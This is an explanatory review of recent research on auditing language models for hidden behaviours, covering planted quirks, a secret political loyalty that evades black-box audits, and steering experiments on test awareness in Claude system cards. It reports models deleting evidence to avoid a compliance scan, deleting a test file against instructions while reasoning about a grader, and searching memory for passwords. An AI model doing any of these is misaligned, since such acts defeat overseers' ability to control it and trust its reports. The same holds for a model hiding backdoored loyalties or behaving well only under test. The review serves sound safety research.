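
Szablewski and colleagues trained 61 small models, each with one of three harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, or bringing up submarines in military discussions. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often, then tested activation oracles, steering and two methods that read likely words from activations. The tools' success at revealing the quirks still varied widely, and the ranking of training methods changed from one quirk to another. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) gave so little usable signal that the researchers left them out of the main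 results.

Real models usually pick up unwanted habits during their main training, along with everything else they learn. To imitate this, researchers rewrote part of the original data for one stage of a model's training and repeated the stage. The hidden behaviour in these models was usually among the hardest to find with oracles and steering. Distillation also made quirks harder to find. Oracles identified a quirk 16.3% of the time when a new model had learned it only from the answers of a model already trained to have it, compared with 41.1% when the model had learned it directly. Most benchmarks add the behaviour to a finished model, so they may overstate how well white-box tools would work on a naturally misaligned one.

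*How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) examines what else the training does to a test model. It measures how much of the original model's knowledge and chat quality the test model keeps, and how easily one can tell its reasoning and activations from the original's. Two of Szablewski and colleagues' models showed the cake quirk equally often, at about 71%, but one answered ordinary questions normally while the other repeated itself. Across 19 of these models, the logit lens worked better on those that had kept more general knowledge, with a rank correlation of 0.76.

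They also trained 163 versions of Llama 3.1 8B to have a medical bias. Some diagnosed rheumatoid arthritis too readily in women, some treated young patients too aggressively, and some gave Asian patients lower doses. An auditing agent could question each model, read its step-by-step reasoning and use white-box tools. SAE features, honesty steering and a word-reading method called the Jacobian lens all helped it find the racial bias, but honesty steering made it worse at finding the age bias.

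Models that better preserved the original model's abilities revealed more about one bias and less about the other. Among models with the racial bias, those with better medical accuracy revealed more about the bias in their activations (a correlation of 0.49), while among models with the gender bias, those with better chat quality revealed less (−0.40). Wang, Bau and Wallace don't claim that preserving a model's abilities causes either difference. Given these results and the earlier finding that more realistic training hides quirks, there is no simple way to correct for an unrealistic test model. A developer who wants to know whether a tool works would have to test it on models made in several ways and look at the whole range of results.

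### A loyalty that black-box audits missed

Black-box tools did best in AuditBench, but they can find a behaviour only if it, or some mention of it, appears in the text they collect. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained three sizes of Qwen 2.5 to favour one politician under a narrow condition. The models encourage users who hold extreme views to act on them if doing so would benefit that politician. They refuse when the condition is absent or when the same conversation concerns another politician.

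The models showed the loyalty in about 70% of conversations that met the condition and in at most 2.5% of conversations that didn't. The researchers then tried five black-box techniques, including direct questions, prefilling and having the model write the user's messages. They also varied how much the auditor knew in advance:

| What the auditor knew | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
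| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
| The condition that triggers the loyalty | 0% |
| The politician's name | 0–17%, depending on model and technique |

The zero results cover 3,150 responses from seven trained models. Petri's longer conversations did no better without the name. With both the name and the condition, Petri brought out the loyalty in 40% to 50% of conversations with the three main models. But the smallest untrained model also gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of conversations, so even this test wouldn't reliably identify a compromised model.

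Each technique had only ten handwritten prompts, whereas the best tools in AuditBench generated large and varied sets. A wider search might therefore have done better, though it would still have had to find both the right politician and the right kind of user. Lamerton and Roger report no tests of white-box tools, so the failure of questioning isn't evidence that SAEs or oracles would have succeeded. Reading the training data did work. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated samples by how concerning they were, and its highest ratings picked out poisoned examples even when these were a small share of the data, though it made more mistakes as the share fell. This method requires access to the training data, which a developer is more likely to have than an outside auditor.

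### Explaining behaviour that nobody planted

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, tested tools on behaviours that arise on their own. Unlike planted behaviours, these have no known answer to check an explanation against, so the researchers scored each explanation by whether it helps someone predict what a model will do when the prompt changes.

For example, Gemma 3 27B explained a short program containing a function called randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 answers, it wrote that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9, although the correct range is 2 to 11. When the researchers renamed the parameters a and b, the error appeared in only 1 of 30 answers, so the original names had caused the mistake.

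An automated system found thousands of such behaviours, mostly in real conversations, and tested possible causes by editing the prompt. The researchers turned the results into claims that a particular edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They counted a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and dropped the rest. Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, then read the original conversation and estimated the probability that each claim was true. In some runs, it could also use an activation oracle, SAE features, or a model that describes activations in words.

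None of the tools helped. On 1,294 claims about Gemma, access to a tool changed the AUC by between −0.012 and +0.004, depending on the tool and its settings, and every confidence interval included zero. The conclusion was the same when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced Opus, and when Claude Fable 5 was left overnight to improve the prompts and settings.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues explain that the same kinds of tools can succeed in auditing games because narrow training leaves traces of the planted behaviour even in unrelated contexts. If a model plays Taboo, an investigator can look for a concept that is present just before the model answers but appears nowhere in the conversation. That concept is likely to be the secret word. With the randomNum mistake, the parameter names are already in the prompt, and the investigator needs to learn that they cause the error. The tools usually showed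 both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely the connection between them. The verbal descriptions stated this connection for only 0.6% of the true claims.

This is a proxy task, since anyone who can edit the prompt could run the experiment instead. The rules also exclude steering, because changing the activations would come close to running it. Opus may already have predicted everything predictable by reading the conversation, which would leave even a perfect tool little to add. The result is still a warning for cases where no such experiment is possible, such as deciding whether a model behaved well because it recognised a test.

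Karvonen, Ong and colleagues also question how often tools lead to hypotheses that nobody would have thought of without them. Such hypotheses are the strongest argument for SAEs as discovery tools. The researchers took four published cases in which verbal descriptions of activations had led to the cause of a behaviour, described only the behaviour to Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5, and asked for five possible causes. In every case, the published cause was among the first three guesses in at least 6 of 10 attempts. One case, planning ahead for a rhyme, is weaker evidence because the models may have known Anthropic's earlier research on rhymes. The researchers accept that tools may still be useful when there is no puzzling behaviour to start from, such as when scanning many conversations or finding a planted quirk.

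### Suppressing awareness of a test

Developers also audit models before release, when the right answer isn't known in advance. A model that recognises a safety test may behave better in it than in real use. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) reports an attempt to measure this effect by steering. Claude Sonnet 4.5 often said it thought it was being tested, so Anthropic looked for directions that represent this awareness and steered the model away from them at every token.

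Anthropic used 14 directions. Ten were SAE features with labels such as "fake or suspicious content" and "living in a simulation or dream". Four of these had become more active on tests of misbehaviour during training, which an outside auditor couldn't find out without earlier versions of the model. Each of the remaining four directions was the difference between the activations for two contrasting prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario".

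The main test used 100 honeypots, invented situations where the model could misbehave, apparently without being caught. Two other tests covered research sabotage and financial crime.

| Test | Model mentioned being tested | Misaligned actions, no steering | Misaligned actions, awareness suppressed | Claude Sonnet 4, no steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots | Over 80% | 0% | 0% to 9%, depending on direction | About 11% |
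| Research sabotage | 100% | 0% | Up to a few percent | Over 40% |
| Financial crime | 10% | 0% | 0% | – |

On the honeypots, suppressing any of the 14 directions made the model mention testing less often, and suppressing some of them also made it misbehave. In one scenario, the model played a company's AI assistant that had been sharing confidential techniques with students. It learned from emails that a coming compliance scan could uncover this, and a maintenance window gave it a chance to delete the evidence without the deletion being logged. Normally, the model refused to do so, without mentioning a test. After Anthropic suppressed the direction representing being in a test, the model did its routine work and then deleted the files. This suggests that awareness of being tested may affect behaviour even when the model doesn't mention it.

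Any strong disturbance might make a model behave worse, so Anthropic repeated the experiment with ten random SAE features at the same strength as the chosen ones. The random features reduced the model's talk of testing by a smaller amount and produced no misaligned actions. They are a good control for the ten chosen features, but a less exact one for the four prompt-based directions, because Anthropic didn't match the strength of those directions to that of the random features.

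Alternatively, a direction might represent ethical behaviour as well as awareness of tests, or the steering might have weakened the model's reasoning. Anthropic thinks the first explanation is unlikely, because neither the prompts nor the texts that activate the features are about right and wrong. It also found that without steering, four of the features in an earlier version of the model predicted which answers would be misaligned slightly better than chance, even among answers that didn't mention testing.

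Anthropic concluded that recognising tests accounts for some, but not all, of Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour. The steered model still behaved no worse than Claude Sonnet 4. The conclusion assumes that suppressing these directions removed most of the model's awareness of being tested. If the model also represents that awareness elsewhere, the effect could be larger. Still, the experiment gave developers an estimate they couldn't have got by reading the model's answers. The auditors already suspected the effect, so they didn't need the tools to discover it.

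### Later system cards

Anthropic repeated the experiment on later models. The April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes three directions used on an early version of the model, all derived from contrasting prompts rather than an SAE. Anthropic also improved the controls by building them in the same way from pairs of sentences unrelated to safety, such as "The train arrived at the station" and "The train left the station". Suppressing test awareness made the model more willing to help with misuse, but had little effect on deception, power-seeking or self-preservation. Overall, the steered model still misbehaved less than the unsteered Claude Opus 4.6.

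The same card estimates how often the model recognises a test without mentioning it. Anthropic used a tool to describe in words the model's activations just before each answer. In automated audits, excluding scenarios that mention testing, 7.6% of the model's turns showed awareness of being tested, most of it unspoken. In transcripts from internal coding work, the share was about 0.3%. The difference suggests that the tool responds to something real, but the exact rates are uncertain. A difference-in-means probe for the same concept was noisy and agreed only weakly with the verbal descriptions.

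SAE features and verbal descriptions also disagreed in one training episode, in which the model deleted a test file despite instructions not to modify any. The descriptions mentioned a grader, although the model's own text never did. The SAE showed features for knowingly breaking rules but none for being graded. Anthropic trusted the descriptions because they mentioned the grader on so many tokens, and suspected that its SAEs lacked the relevant feature. It didn't test whether this hidden reasoning about a grader affected the model's behaviour.

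Anthropic has continued to use white-box analysis in its assessments. In its June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5, it reports that the model sometimes takes reckless actions for a user, and its analysis of the model's activations indicates that the model is aware of crossing a line as it does so. Anthropic also reports that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations largely distinguish tests from real use, but that this has had only modest effects on the model's behaviour so far. The September 2026 card for Mythos 5.1 again includes white-box analyses, which Anthropic uses to judge how far it can trust its other alignment tests.

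A steering experiment on Mythos Preview shows how easily an auditor could misread such results. In a coding session, the model had searched a computer's memory for passwords it wasn't supposed to have. When Anthropic suppressed a feature labelled "unsafe and risky code", the model stopped searching and did the task by ordinary means. When Anthropic strengthened the feature, the model also searched less, because it now called the task unsafe and refused. Anthropic thinks the feature represents both the risky action and disapproval of it. An auditor who had only suppressed the feature might have concluded that it causes the searching, and one who had only strengthened it might have concluded that it prevents the searching.
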